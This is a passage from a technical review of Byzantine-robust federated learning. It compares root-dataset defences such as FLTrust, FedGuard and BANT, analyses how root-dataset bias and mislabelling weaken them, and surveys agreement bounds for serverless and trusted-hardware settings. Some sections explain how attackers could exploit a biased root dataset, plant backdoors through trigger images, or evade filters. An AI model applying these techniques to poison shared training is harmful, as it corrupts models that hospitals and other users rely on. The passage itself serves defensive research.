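The server in these tests had 4,000 to 5,000 trusted examples, nearly as many as each client. Kritharakis and colleagues do not report how accurate a model trained on those examples alone would have been. It might have been quite accurate, since 100 digits were enough for 79% accuracy in Cao and colleagues' tests.

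### FedGuard with 90% malicious clients

Jiang and colleagues report the highest accuracies with 90% malicious clients. In their method, FedGuard, the server gives every client the same few clean images to train on along with its own data. An honest client's model becomes very confident about these images, and poisoning tends to reduce that confidence. Before training starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then excludes every client the classifier flags.

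With 27 of 30 clients malicious and seven kinds of attack in every round, the accuracies on evenly split data were:

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 98.6% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| FedGuard | 96.2% | 87.9% | 97.8% |
| FLTrust | 26.2% | 23.6% | 3.3% |
| Median | 75.7% | 63.4% | 0.4% |

The clean images make up 0.01% of each dataset, which is seven images of digits or five of traffic signs. Jiang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a model trained only on these images, but it must be low for traffic signs, because five images can cover at most five of the 43 classes. The model therefore learned nearly everything from the three honest clients.

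FLTrust used the same tiny root dataset, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform with the about 100 examples it was designed for.

The median's 75.7% on digits suggests that the attack was far from the worst case. The 27 malicious clients could have set the median by all sending the same update, but they used different attacks without coordinating, so their effects partly cancelled out. Some of the attacks were also mild. One only halved the model's parameters, and another added random noise.

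Another rule in the comparison is given the correct number of attackers and uses the clean images to keep the updates that most reduce the loss. It matched FedGuard on traffic signs, at 97.8%, but scored 9.7% on digits, about the same as guessing. This inconsistency makes it difficult to generalise from one dataset to another.

FedGuard's classifier learns from simulated versions of known attacks, and the test includes only known attacks, seven in all, so its performance against unfamiliar ones is unknown. Every malicious client also receives the images that the server will use to judge it. An attacker could try to keep its model's outputs on those few images unchanged while degrading its outputs on other images, but Jiang and colleagues do not test this.

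Jiang and colleagues' results for unevenly split data are hard to explain. FedGuard reached 92.9% on digits, again with three honest clients out of 30. But the split was so uneven that a single client would typically receive most of the images of any given digit. On average, the three honest clients would together hold most of the images of only one digit out of ten. The model could hardly have learned the other nine from seven clean images, and Jiang and colleagues do not say how it learned them.

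### Chance and the choice of round

Most of these results come from very few runs. Mai et al. and Kritharakis et al. each averaged their results over three runs, while *Federated Art Chase* ran each configuration once.

Accuracy from a single run can be off by several percentage points. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* reports one run of Grad-BANT under 70% IPM at each of several compression levels. Accuracy was 87.5% when clients sent updates at 70% of full size, 82.7% at 50% and 87.0% at 30%. The drop at 50% has no obvious cause and is probably chance. Differences of four or five points between methods in the same paper are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

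Results also vary more when most clients are malicious. In one of Mai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy varied from run to run by about 0.3 points with no malicious clients and by about 8 points when 60% of clients were malicious.

Reporting accuracy from the best round makes some results look better than what a server would obtain. With 100 root images and 60% label flipping, Grad-BANT's accuracy was 84.4% in its best round but 68.3% after the last of 100 rounds, still far above the 28.7% from the root images alone. With 1,500 root images, the best and last accuracies were almost the same, at 84.0% and 83.5%.

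The researchers could identify the best round because they had thousands of labelled test images. A server with only 100 clean images would find this difficult. With 100 unused images, it could measure an accuracy of 80% only to within about four percentage points. Its own images would give a less reliable estimate because it has already used them to score every update.

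## How clean and representative the root dataset must be, and who could supply one

Researchers disagree about whether a real server could get the clean examples these methods need. Cao and colleagues consider them cheap, because a provider can pay people to label 100 examples. Molodtsov and colleagues object that some methods unrealistically require a representative sample of all clients' data. Both can be right, since Cao's claim is about the root dataset's size and Molodtsov's is about its contents. In experiments, the contents have mattered much more than the size.

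### Size and coverage

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with root datasets of 50 to 500 examples, using digit data split unevenly among clients, 20% of which were malicious. Going beyond their usual 100 root examples improved the results only slightly.

*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* reports a similar test in which Grad-BANT trained on CIFAR-10 photos for 100 rounds while 60% of clients maliciously flipped their labels.

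| Root dataset | Accuracy in the best round | Accuracy in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| 500 images | 84.1% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 images | 83.9% | 62.2% |
| 1,500 images | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| 2,000 images | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| 1,500 images, in greyscale | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 1,500 images, strongly distorted | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 1,500 images, 5 of 10 classes | 82.8% | 63.6% |
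| 1,500 images, 2 of 10 classes | 16.0% | 10.2% |

The size of the root dataset hardly affected the best accuracy, but it did affect stability. With 1,000 images or fewer, accuracy had fallen by 16 to 22 percentage points by the last round. All four runs with at least 1,500 images and all ten classes ended at or near their best. A likely reason is that the true gradient shrinks late in training, and the sampling error of a small root dataset then outweighs it. The exact size at which training becomes stable is uncertain, because the table has only one result for each size.

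Removing the colour from the root images lowered accuracy by about one point, and strongly distorting them lowered it by about eight. Missing classes did more harm. A root dataset with only two classes was useless even with 1,500 images, while 100 images covering all ten classes brought the model to 84.4% accuracy in its best round.

A random sample easily covers every class in CIFAR-10, because all ten are equally common. If a class makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 examples misses it about 37% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 300 examples, or about 3,000 if the class makes up 0.1% of the data. A provider can instead collect a few examples of every class, but only if it knows which classes its clients have.

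### A root dataset biased towards one class

Cao and colleagues also tested root datasets that contain every class but over-represent one. With a bias of 0.6, for example, 60 of the 100 root examples come from one class and the other classes share the remaining 40. The table gives FLTrust's error rates, first without an attack and then under the adaptive attack, with 20% malicious clients.

| Dataset | No bias | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.8 |
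|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Clothing | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 |
| Tissue images | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 |
| Digits, split unevenly | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 |
| Phone sensors | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 |

A root dataset bias of 0.4 did little damage except on CIFAR-10, where the error under attack rose from 0.20 to 0.27. At a bias of 0.8, FLTrust failed under attack on all five datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it did no better than guessing even without an attack.

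Bias in the root dataset usually destroyed the protection against attacks before it noticeably reduced accuracy without an attack. On the clothing dataset, a bias of 0.6 raised the error from 0.11 to only 0.15 without an attack, but to 0.90 with one. A provider that tested its system only with honest clients would have seen little sign of the problem.

On digits split evenly among clients, with a bias of 0.6, an attack designed for Krum raised the error to 0.89, while the adaptive attack raised it to only 0.12. The tolerance for bias may therefore be lower than results under the adaptive attack suggest. It is probably lower still with a malicious majority, which Cao and colleagues did not test in combination with bias.

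A later paper on attacks, *XFED* (2026), confirms that FLTrust is sensitive to the mix of classes. On a dataset of customer purchases, raising the bias from 0.1 to 0.7 lowered accuracy from 73.91% to 61.9%.

### Why bias helps the attacker

A root dataset defines which updates look normal. If it underrepresents some kind of data, honest clients with that data get low trust scores, and attackers can undo those clients' contributions with little effort.

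Suppose half of the honest clients are general hospitals, whose updates all point along (1, 0), and half are children's hospitals, whose updates all point along (0, 1). All updates have length 1. If 80% of the root examples come from general hospitals, the server update points along (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with the general hospitals' updates and 0.24 with the children's hospitals' updates. FLTrust weights the updates by these similarities, so even without an attack, its average points along (0.8, 0.2) and reproduces the bias of the root dataset, although the two kinds of hospital are equally common.

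An attacker who wants the model to fail on children can send the update (0.79, −0.61). This update has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the server update because it improves the model for adults. The attacker therefore gets about two and a half times as much weight as an honest children's hospital, and uses it to make the model worse for children.

The number of attackers needed has a simple formula. Let v be the cosine of an honest children's hospital, which contributes v to the model's progress on children. The most harm one malicious client can do to that progress is (1 − v)/2. With f malicious clients out of n, the two effects cancel when

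$$\frac{n-f}{2}\,v = f\,\frac{1-v}{2}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{f}{n} = v$$

| Root examples from general and children's hospitals | Score of a general hospital | Score of a children's hospital | Malicious share that stops progress on children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 55% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 24% |
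| 90% and 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 11% |

In this example, FLTrust withstands a malicious majority if the root dataset is balanced, but with a 70/30 split it already tolerates a smaller malicious share than the median's theoretical limit of one half. Real updates from the two kinds of hospital would overlap, since much of what a model learns from adults also applies to children, and this overlap would raise the scores of children's hospitals.

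### Unusual but honest clients

Even without an attack, a filter can reject updates from honest clients whose data differs from the server's. Mai and colleagues gave their server synthetic handwriting that differed noticeably from the clients' real samples. In one setting with no malicious clients, accuracy was 85.5% without a filter and 61.1% with the angle-based filter. Training on the server's own data had moved the model to a point where every client's update conflicted with the server's gradient, so the filter rejected them all.

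Filtering can also be worse than using a robust rule alone. With 30% malicious clients and no training at the server, the geometric median alone reached 83.0% accuracy, but adding either filter reduced accuracy to about 71%. Mai and colleagues attribute the drop to the filters removing honest updates that the median could have used. When the server also trained lightly on its own data, the loss-based filter helped, and accuracy rose to 84.7%.

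One proposal is for the server to count how often the filter rejects each client and treat a high count as a sign of malice. This would exclude persistent attackers, but also honest clients whose data the root dataset does not cover. A children's hospital that scored low in one round because the root dataset did not cover its patients would score low in later rounds for the same reason.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. If 2% of clients have unusual data and the model fails for all of them, overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. To detect the failure, a provider would have to measure accuracy separately for each group, which requires examples from each group.

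### Wrong labels and poisoned roots

Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, which they say could happen if the provider collects its examples from the Internet or an insider tampers with them. They did not test either case, but a short calculation suggests that a few wrong labels could matter a great deal late in training.

Training a classifier on an image pushes up the output for the class on the image's label and pushes down the output for every other class. In the standard training method, which *Federated Art Chase* analyses in detail, the upward push has strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the labelled class. The downward push on each other class is equal to that class's probability.

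Suppose the root dataset contains ten images of the digit seven, one of them labelled as a one. Early in training, the model gives each image a probability of 0.1 of being a seven. The nine correctly labelled images push the output for seven up by 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, and the mislabelled one pushes it down by 0.1. Later, when the probability has risen to 0.99 for each image, the correctly labelled images push the output up by only 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while the mislabelled one pushes it down by 0.99.

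The server's update then pushes the model to classify sevens as something else. Malicious clients who relabel their sevens as ones get high trust scores, and honest clients may get low ones. In general, if a share ε of a class's root examples are mislabelled, whether by accident or on purpose, they outweigh the correct ones once the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds 1 − ε.

An insider could also plant a backdoor by adding a few root images that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. Updates that install the backdoor would then reduce the root loss, so they would receive better loss-based scores.

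Because a root dataset is small, each wrong label matters more, but the labels are also easier to check. Several people can independently label the same 100 images. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the root dataset into parts with different levels of trust, so that the most trusted examples have the most influence on aggregation, but they leave this for future work.

### Where clean examples could come from

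Molodtsov and colleagues argue that giving the server a representative sample of all clients' data would undermine "the fundamental achievements of federated learning regarding privacy". Cao and colleagues suggest that employees can make the root dataset's examples instead.

Having employees supply the root data avoids collecting users' private data, but employees may differ from users. A company's staff may type in fewer languages than its customers do, or have fewer rare diseases than a hospital's patients. Cao and colleagues did not test the effect of this mismatch in their main experiments, because they drew the root examples at random from the clients' clean data. A real server could not do that without collecting private data.

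**Public data** can work when the task is standardised. Molodtsov and colleagues trained a model to detect heart conditions from electrocardiograms at five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The server's root dataset was 100 records from PTB-XL, a public collection unconnected with the five hospitals. They tested an attack by 80% of the clients, leaving only one honest hospital. The table gives the F1 score for atrial fibrillation, which is high only if the model finds most cases and raises few false alarms.

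| Method | F1 with no attack | F1 with four of five hospitals malicious |
|---|---|---|
| SimBANT | 0.790 | 0.783 |
| BANT | 0.830 | 0.676 |
| FLTrust | 0.800 | 0.125 |

These results are encouraging because the hospital data are real and the root dataset came from elsewhere. However, the comparison lacks a model trained on the 100 public records alone, so it does not show how much the honest hospital contributed.

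Synthetic data can also be enough. Mai and colleagues made artificial handwriting by printing each character in a cursive font at five angles and four sizes, which gave 20 images for each of 45 classes. Many of the real classes contain both capital and small letters, but the artificial ones contain only one form. For their photo experiments, they took images from another public dataset that has no frogs, even though frogs are one of the ten classes. With these root datasets, the server still far outperformed the root-only baseline when 60% of clients were malicious. A root dataset can therefore be useful for judging updates even if it is too poor to train a good model.

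In *Federated Art Chase*, the provider reused examples from its earlier training as the root dataset. These were ordinary sketches, while the clients' sketches were especially difficult for the first version of the model. FLTrust weakened the backdoor despite this difference in difficulty.

Attackers can also get public data, but Zhao and Wan's guarantee requires a secret root dataset. A server could choose its 100 records from a large public collection and keep the choice secret, so that an attacker could only estimate the root gradient. Jiang and colleagues suggest building the root dataset by hand or from open data, but their server sends the examples to every client, so the dataset is not secret at all.

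**Examples from clients** would solve the coverage problem, since often only certain clients have unusual data. In *CELEST* (2022), a federated system for detecting cyberattacks, each participating client keeps a small trust dataset. It tests every new global model on these examples, and if performance has dropped, it sends the server an alert along with the examples. Because clients hold different examples, one may notice an attack that another misses. But an alert comes only after the model has become worse, and a malicious client could raise false alarms with fabricated examples.

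Jiang and colleagues describe another design, DiverseFL, by Prakash and colleagues. Before training, each client uploads a few representative samples to secure hardware at the server, a protected part of the processor designed to hide data even from the machine's operator. The server uses these samples to judge updates. If it judges each client by that client's own samples, updates from a children's hospital no longer have to resemble those from a general hospital.

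A client that is malicious from the start can mislabel the samples it supplies in the same way as its training data, so that its harmful updates match the samples. Someone would have to verify the samples to prevent this, but the hardware that keeps them private also makes them harder to inspect. Samples from an unverified client therefore can't serve as a root of trust in the way that employee-labelled data can.

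### How realistic malicious majorities are

A root dataset's ability to withstand a malicious majority matters only if such majorities occur. The main reason to expect them is that identities can be easy to create. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur argued that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can almost always pose as many participants. Cao and colleagues accordingly assume that malicious clients may be fake or may be real clients that an attacker has taken over.

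A federated server can act as the central authority by controlling who joins, so the number of fake clients an attacker can create depends on how hard it is to register. To make up half of all clients, an attacker needs as many fake clients as there are honest ones, which means 20 in a project with 20 honest volunteers and a million in an app with a million honest participants.

Jiang and colleagues argue that attackers can easily control many devices, and write that more than 90% of registered accounts on some mobile operating systems may already be compromised. Their source is a 2019 paper, *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations*. Fake social-network accounts show that mass registration is possible, but they are not compromised phones, and the figure is weak evidence of what share of clients in a federated system are malicious.

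*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues, by contrast, that large production systems are likely to have only a very small share of malicious clients, and that much poisoning research assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. If one client in 1,000 is malicious and the server draws 50 at random, about 5% of rounds include at least one malicious client. The chance that at least half of the clients in a round are malicious is about 1 in 10^61.

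This calculation assumes that every client is equally likely to take part. A phone may be available for training only when it is idle and charging, while a fake client can be available all the time. If 1% of registered clients are fakes that are always available, and each real phone is available 1% of the time, about half of the available clients are fake. The malicious share in a round can therefore be much larger than the share among registered clients, depending on how the server selects clients.

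*XFED* disputes Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. In its attack, compromised clients do not communicate with each other or know the server's aggregation rule. Each one uses how far the global model moves between rounds to estimate how large a harmful update can be without the server rejecting it. In one set of tests, this attack defeated five defences with 5% malicious clients, while earlier attacks needed 20%.

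The paper recommends FLTrust when a provider can collect a small trusted root dataset, because FLTrust was the most consistent defence in tests with up to 30% malicious clients. Otherwise, it recommends Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. It claims only that realistic attackers can compromise "a modest fraction of clients", for instance with malware. Its case for a root dataset therefore concerns malicious minorities and doesn't depend on malicious majorities ever occurring.

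Small networks can have a faulty majority without any fake or dishonest clients. Molodtsov and colleagues note that hospitals often get labels partly from automated systems. If three hospitals in a network of five used the same faulty labelling software, their updates would resemble each other and outnumber the correct ones. A root dataset labelled independently by doctors could reveal the error.

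Open projects for training language models come closest to the situation Douceur described, because strangers can join them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe one in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). Anyone could register to help train a 1.2-billion-parameter model and earn digital tokens for useful updates. The system scored an update by comparing the model's loss before and after applying it, much as Zeno and BANT do, and kept a running rating of each participant.

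Such payments give people a reason to register several identities and submit the same work under each, so the system also checks that participants perform different computations. The finished model was competitive with conventionally trained ones for the same number of training steps. This suggests that loss-based scoring can work with open enrolment, but we can't tell from the model's quality how many participants were dishonest. Clean examples were also easier to get than they would be for a network of hospitals, because language models are trained largely on public text.

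## What changes when the server itself cannot be trusted

Without an honest server, the participants must agree among themselves, and a malicious participant can send conflicting messages to the others. The Byzantine generals bound then applies again, so learning needs n ≥ 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f malicious ones, unless signatures or trusted hardware prevent participants from sending conflicting messages.

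There are practical reasons to do without a server. It is a single point of failure, and its one global update may not suit every client (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025, *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*). Whoever runs the server also controls the training objective, the model architecture and the aggregation rule (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026, *GISKARD*).

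### Peers that receive different updates

In a peer-to-peer system, each peer sends its update to all the others and aggregates what it receives with its own. Suppose there are three peers, one malicious, and each aggregates by taking the median. The two honest peers hold the values 0 and 10. The malicious peer sends −100 to the first and 100 to the second. The first takes the median of −100, 0 and 10 and stays at 0, while the second takes the median of 0, 10 and 100 and stays at 10. The honest peers get no closer to agreement however many times this exchange is repeated.

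Adding a fourth peer solves the problem. Suppose the three honest peers hold 0, 5 and 10, and each drops the smallest and largest of the four values it has and averages the other two. A peer that receives −100 from the attacker gets 2.5, and one that receives 100 gets 7.5. The attacker cannot push the results further apart than that, so the gap between honest peers at least halves in every round.

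*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2020) proves that learning without a trusted server is equivalent to a task called averaging agreement. Each honest peer starts with a vector. The honest peers must bring their vectors as close together as desired, while moving the average of those vectors by at most a constant C times the largest initial distance between any two of them. One direction of the equivalence holds because, if each peer's loss is the squared distance between the model and its own vector, the best shared model is the average of the honest vectors. An algorithm that can learn can therefore also do averaging agreement.

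El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume an asynchronous network, which has no limit on message delays. In such a network, averaging agreement is impossible when n ≤ 3f. For example, 3f peers could form three groups of f. Group A is honest and holds 0, group B is honest and holds 10, and group C is malicious. The network delays every message between A and B, while C tells A that it holds 0 and tells B that it holds 10. The peers in A cannot wait for B, because B's f members might be malicious and never reply. The messages A has received are also consistent with A and C being honest and all holding 0. In that case the honest vectors would be identical, so A must output their average, 0. By the same reasoning, B must output 10.

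The paper gives two algorithms that work above this limit:

- **Minimum-diameter averaging** needs n ≥ 6f + 1. Each peer looks for the most tightly clustered set of vectors, leaving out f of those it received, and averages that set.
- **Reliable broadcast with a trimmed mean** needs only n ≥ 3f + 1. The broadcast step holds each malicious peer to a single vector, and the peers then trim as in the example with four peers.

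The trimmed mean tolerates more malicious peers than minimum-diameter averaging but guarantees less accuracy. The gradient that remains at the end of training can be as large as about C times the biggest difference between honest peers' gradients. With 100 peers, 10 of them malicious, no asynchronous algorithm can achieve a C below 0.22. The paper's formulas give 0.69 for minimum-diameter averaging and 4.2 for the trimmed mean, so the trimmed mean's guarantee is about six times weaker.

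In a synchronous network, where messages arrive on time, El-Mhamdi and colleagues put the two requirements at 4f + 1 and 2f + 1. The 2f + 1 figure can hold only if signatures or some other mechanism prevent equivocation. Otherwise, three generals could use the algorithm to agree on an approximate time of attack despite one traitor, which Lamport and colleagues proved impossible. The commander would send out a time, and each lieutenant would use the time he received as his starting vector. If the commander were loyal, all the loyal generals would start with the same vector, and the algorithm could not change it. If he were a traitor, the algorithm would bring the two lieutenants' times close together.

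### Several servers with one model

A provider can also keep the server but run several copies, in case an attacker takes over some of them. The textbook method is to have the copies agree on every update in exactly the same order. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, consider this impractical, because the copies would have to keep exchanging vectors of up to several hundred megabytes. Their algorithm, ByzSGD, lets the servers' models drift apart slightly and periodically pulls them back together:

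1. Every server sends its model to every client.
2. Each client takes the coordinate-wise median of the models it receives, computes a gradient there and sends it to every server.
3. Each server combines the gradients by minimum-diameter averaging and updates its model.
4. Every few rounds, the servers exchange models and each takes the median.

In an asynchronous network, ByzSGD needs at least 3f + 1 clients to tolerate f malicious clients, and at least 3s + 2 servers to tolerate s malicious servers. With 100 clients and five servers, it can tolerate up to 33 malicious clients and one malicious server. The convergence proof assumes that all honest clients have the same data distribution.

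The limit on clients arises because malicious clients may send nothing, not because they may equivocate. A server can therefore wait for only n − f gradients. Up to f of those may be malicious, so an honest majority requires n − f ≥ 2f + 1. The same calculation for the servers gives 3s + 1. The extra server keeps the median from always being at the edge of the honest models, so the models move closer together on average.

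If messages arrive on time, silence no longer helps the attacker, and the requirement for clients drops to 2f + 1, which restores the one-half limit. The requirement for servers, which have to stay close to one another, remains 3s + 2, so more than two thirds of them must still be honest.

### Why long vectors can need more peers

Agreeing on a vector can be harder than agreeing on a number, depending on which results are acceptable. A natural requirement is that the output be a weighted average of the honest inputs. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of those inputs.

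Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, show that agreeing on each coordinate separately does not meet this requirement. In their example, three honest participants hold the probability lists (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Coordinate-by-coordinate agreement can produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Every coordinate lies within the honest range, but they add up to only one half, so the result isn't a list of probabilities.

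They prove that exact agreement on a point in the convex hull of d-dimensional inputs is possible in a synchronous network if and only if

$$n \ge \max\big(3f+1,\ (d+1)f+1\big)$$

Four participants are too few for three dimensions. Suppose they hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and any one of them might be malicious. The output must then lie in the convex hull of every group of three. If participant 1 is malicious, the other three all have 0 in the first coordinate, so the output must too. The same argument for participants 2 and 3 makes the other coordinates 0. But if participant 4 is malicious, the coordinates of each honest vector add up to 1, so the output's must too, and no point satisfies all four conditions.

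This argument does not depend on messages between participants, so the (d + 1)f + 1 requirement also applies to an honest server if its output must lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs. For a single number (d = 1), the requirement is 2f + 1, the familiar one-half limit. Only the 3f + 1 part of the formula comes from equivocation.

In an asynchronous network, even approximate agreement needs n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1. Mendes and Herlihy found similar results independently in 2013. The table gives the number of participants needed to tolerate a single malicious one.

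| Dimensions | Synchronous, exact | Asynchronous, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,002 | 1,000,003 |

Researchers are still making these algorithms faster. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) presents an algorithm that shrinks the radius of the region containing the honest vectors to 0.707 of its previous value each round. The best earlier method shrank the spread of the vectors to about 0.935 of its previous value. A thousandfold reduction takes 20 rounds at the new rate and 104 at the old one. The number of participants needed does not change, however. Cambus and colleagues also call the standard convex-hull algorithm "only of theoretical interest" for machine learning, where models have far more parameters than there are peers.

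Learning algorithms avoid the dimension requirement by providing weaker guarantees. Averaging agreement limits only how far the average moves, and coordinate-wise rules guarantee only that each parameter stays within the range of honest peers' values. Cambus and colleagues use such ranges to approximate the geometric median, but their guaranteed approximation factor for a model with d parameters is 2√d, or 2,000 for a million parameters. The number of parameters then affects the accuracy of the guarantee instead of how many peers are required.

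### GISKARD

The method of Touat and colleagues computes a coordinate-wise median among up to a million peers without a server and without revealing any peer's update. It finds the median of each parameter by counting how many peers have a value of at most p. If at least about half do, the next p is lower, and otherwise it is higher. For values between −1 and 1, eleven counts locate the median to within about 0.001.

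Each peer answers 1 or 0 and splits its answer into secret shares, one for each member of a small committee. The committee checks that the hidden answer is 0 or 1 and counts anything else as 0, so a malicious peer can change the count by at most one. Committees add up the answers and pass the totals up a tree to a root committee. The root committee adds random noise for privacy, reveals the noisy total and announces the next p.

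GISKARD requires f < n/4, messages that arrive on time, and an infrastructure that certifies each peer's cryptographic key. With 100 peers it tolerates at most 24 malicious ones, fewer than the 33 allowed by the generals' bound. The median search alone would tolerate any f < n/2. The stricter limit comes from forming the committees and from the way they check answers. They do this by multiplying hidden numbers, using a method that works only if fewer than a quarter of each committee is malicious.

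The proofs also assume that the attacker chooses which peers to corrupt before the protocol starts. This matters because committees have on the order of log n peers and stay the same from round to round. An attacker who could wait for the committees to form would need to corrupt only part of the root committee to control the result, even in a network of a million peers.

### Hardware that prevents equivocation

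The closest classical counterpart to a root dataset is a small trusted component inside each machine, which resists tampering and does one simple job correctly even if the machine's owner is malicious. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007) proposed such a component in *Attested Append-Only Memory* (A2M). It keeps a log, and the machine can add statements to the log but cannot change past entries. Because the component certifies each entry, a machine cannot show two receivers different statements for the same place in the log.

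Later designs need only a counter. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) traces the development from A2M to TrInc to MinBFT, whose component gives every statement the next number in an unbroken sequence. Suppose a malicious leader gets number 7 for "attack" and number 8 for "retreat", and sends the first to Anna and the second to Boris. Boris sees that number 7 is missing and does not act on number 8. If he later obtains number 7, he has proof that the leader contradicted itself. In other systems, the component prevents the contradiction by certifying only one statement for each step of the protocol.

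A calculation about votes shows how this lowers the requirement. Since f machines may stay silent, a decision can wait for at most n − f votes. Any two groups of n − f machines have at least n − 2f members in common. Without trusted components, malicious members of the overlap can vote for different decisions in the two groups, so the overlap must include an honest machine:

$$n - 2f \ge f + 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge 3f+1$$

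If no machine can vote both ways, an overlap of one machine is enough, even a malicious one:

$$n - 2f \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge 2f+1$$

With seven machines, the number of malicious ones that the system can tolerate rises from two to three.

In an asynchronous network, the components must be combined with signatures to lower the number of participants required. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) proves that agreement still needs n > 3f if equivocation is prevented but participants cannot prove to others what they have received. Without that proof, a lieutenant can still misreport the commander's order, even if the commander can issue only one.

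Signatures alone handle equivocation when messages arrive on time, so the hardware matters most in networks with unpredictable delays. There it cannot lower the requirement below 2f + 1 machines. If half the machines may be malicious, each half of the network must be able to decide without the other, and two honest halves may decide differently when the connection between them is slow. This can happen without any machine lying, which is why systems that tolerate only crashes also need 2f + 1 machines. A malicious machine with a trusted component can still make false statements. *SoK* (2026), a study of the Tendermint family of blockchain protocols, notes that such a machine becomes "a non-equivocating Byzantine one, not a correct one".

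Equipping only some machines may achieve nothing. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Fault Lines*, prove that if m of n machines have trusted hardware, agreement is possible exactly when

$$f < \max\left(\frac{n}{3},\ \frac{m}{2}\right)$$

With 100 machines, the limit is 33 malicious ones whether none have the hardware or 66 do. It rises to 39 when 80 have it and 49 when all do. Suppose 68 machines have it, 34 of the 100 may be malicious, and a slow connection splits those 68 in half. The 32 machines without the hardware can then send different messages to each half.

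### Criticism of trusted components

Bessani and colleagues were replying to Gupta and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that protocols with 2f + 1 machines can leave users waiting. Such a protocol may carry out a request once f + 1 machines have accepted it. If f of them are malicious and do not reply, the user hears from only one, but needs f + 1 matching replies to be sure of the result. Gupta and colleagues recommend keeping 3f + 1 machines and using trusted hardware for speed. Bessani and colleagues answer that older protocols without trusted hardware can have the same problem, and that designers can fix it without adding machines.

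A more basic difficulty is that a component has to keep a record of what it has certified. *TEE is not a Healer* (2025) explains that when a machine loses power, its stored state is outside the protected area. The component encrypts that state, but an attacker can restore an older copy. A counter that had reached 8 might then restart at 7 and certify a second statement with the number 8. The paper proves that reliable shared storage can need as many machines to withstand such rollbacks as to withstand arbitrary misbehaviour. If all f faulty machines can suffer rollbacks, the requirement is again 3f + 1 machines.

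*Chimera* (2026) describes a problem with hardware counters that survive a restart. If the machine advances the counter before saving its state, a crash between the two steps leaves a mismatch that looks just like an attack. If it saves first, an attacker can save several states under the same counter value and later restore any of them. Wen and colleagues leave rollback to separate defences and exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip by observing its behaviour. Their bound therefore depends on the hardware working as intended.

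### Trusted hardware and trusted data compared

A trusted component provides certainty about messages but can't show whether their contents are true, which is why a root dataset is still useful as evidence. In the earlier example with five clients near 0 and five near 10, A2M logs would certify all ten reports, including the false ones, and the server would still need clean examples to tell which were false.

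Clean examples do not prevent equivocation, though. Suppose two honest peers hold copies of the same root dataset, and a malicious peer sends each of them a different update that improves the model on those examples. Both updates pass the test, so the honest peers' models diverge.

The two kinds of trust also fail differently. A working component provides its guarantee in full, and its designers can verify it because its job is so small. A root dataset is representative only to some degree, and an attacker can exploit whatever it leaves out.

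In a synchronous network, peers could combine signatures with a shared root dataset and do without a server, even if most of them were malicious. Signed broadcast would give all honest peers the same list of updates for any number f of malicious peers. If the honest peers started from the same model and applied the same deterministic rule, such as FLTrust, with the same root dataset, they would all compute the same new model. The model's quality would still depend on the rule and the data, as it does with a server. But the malicious peers would also have the root dataset, so it could not be secret, and someone trustworthy would have to supply it at the start.

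This combination does not work when delays are unpredictable, because a root dataset cannot show whether a silent peer is malicious or merely slow.

### Each peer's own data as a root

Peers already trust their own data. An honest peer could test every update it receives on that data, much as BANT's server does with the root dataset. If it accepts only updates that reduce its loss on its own examples, and takes small enough steps, the other peers cannot make its model worse on those examples, even if all of them are malicious.

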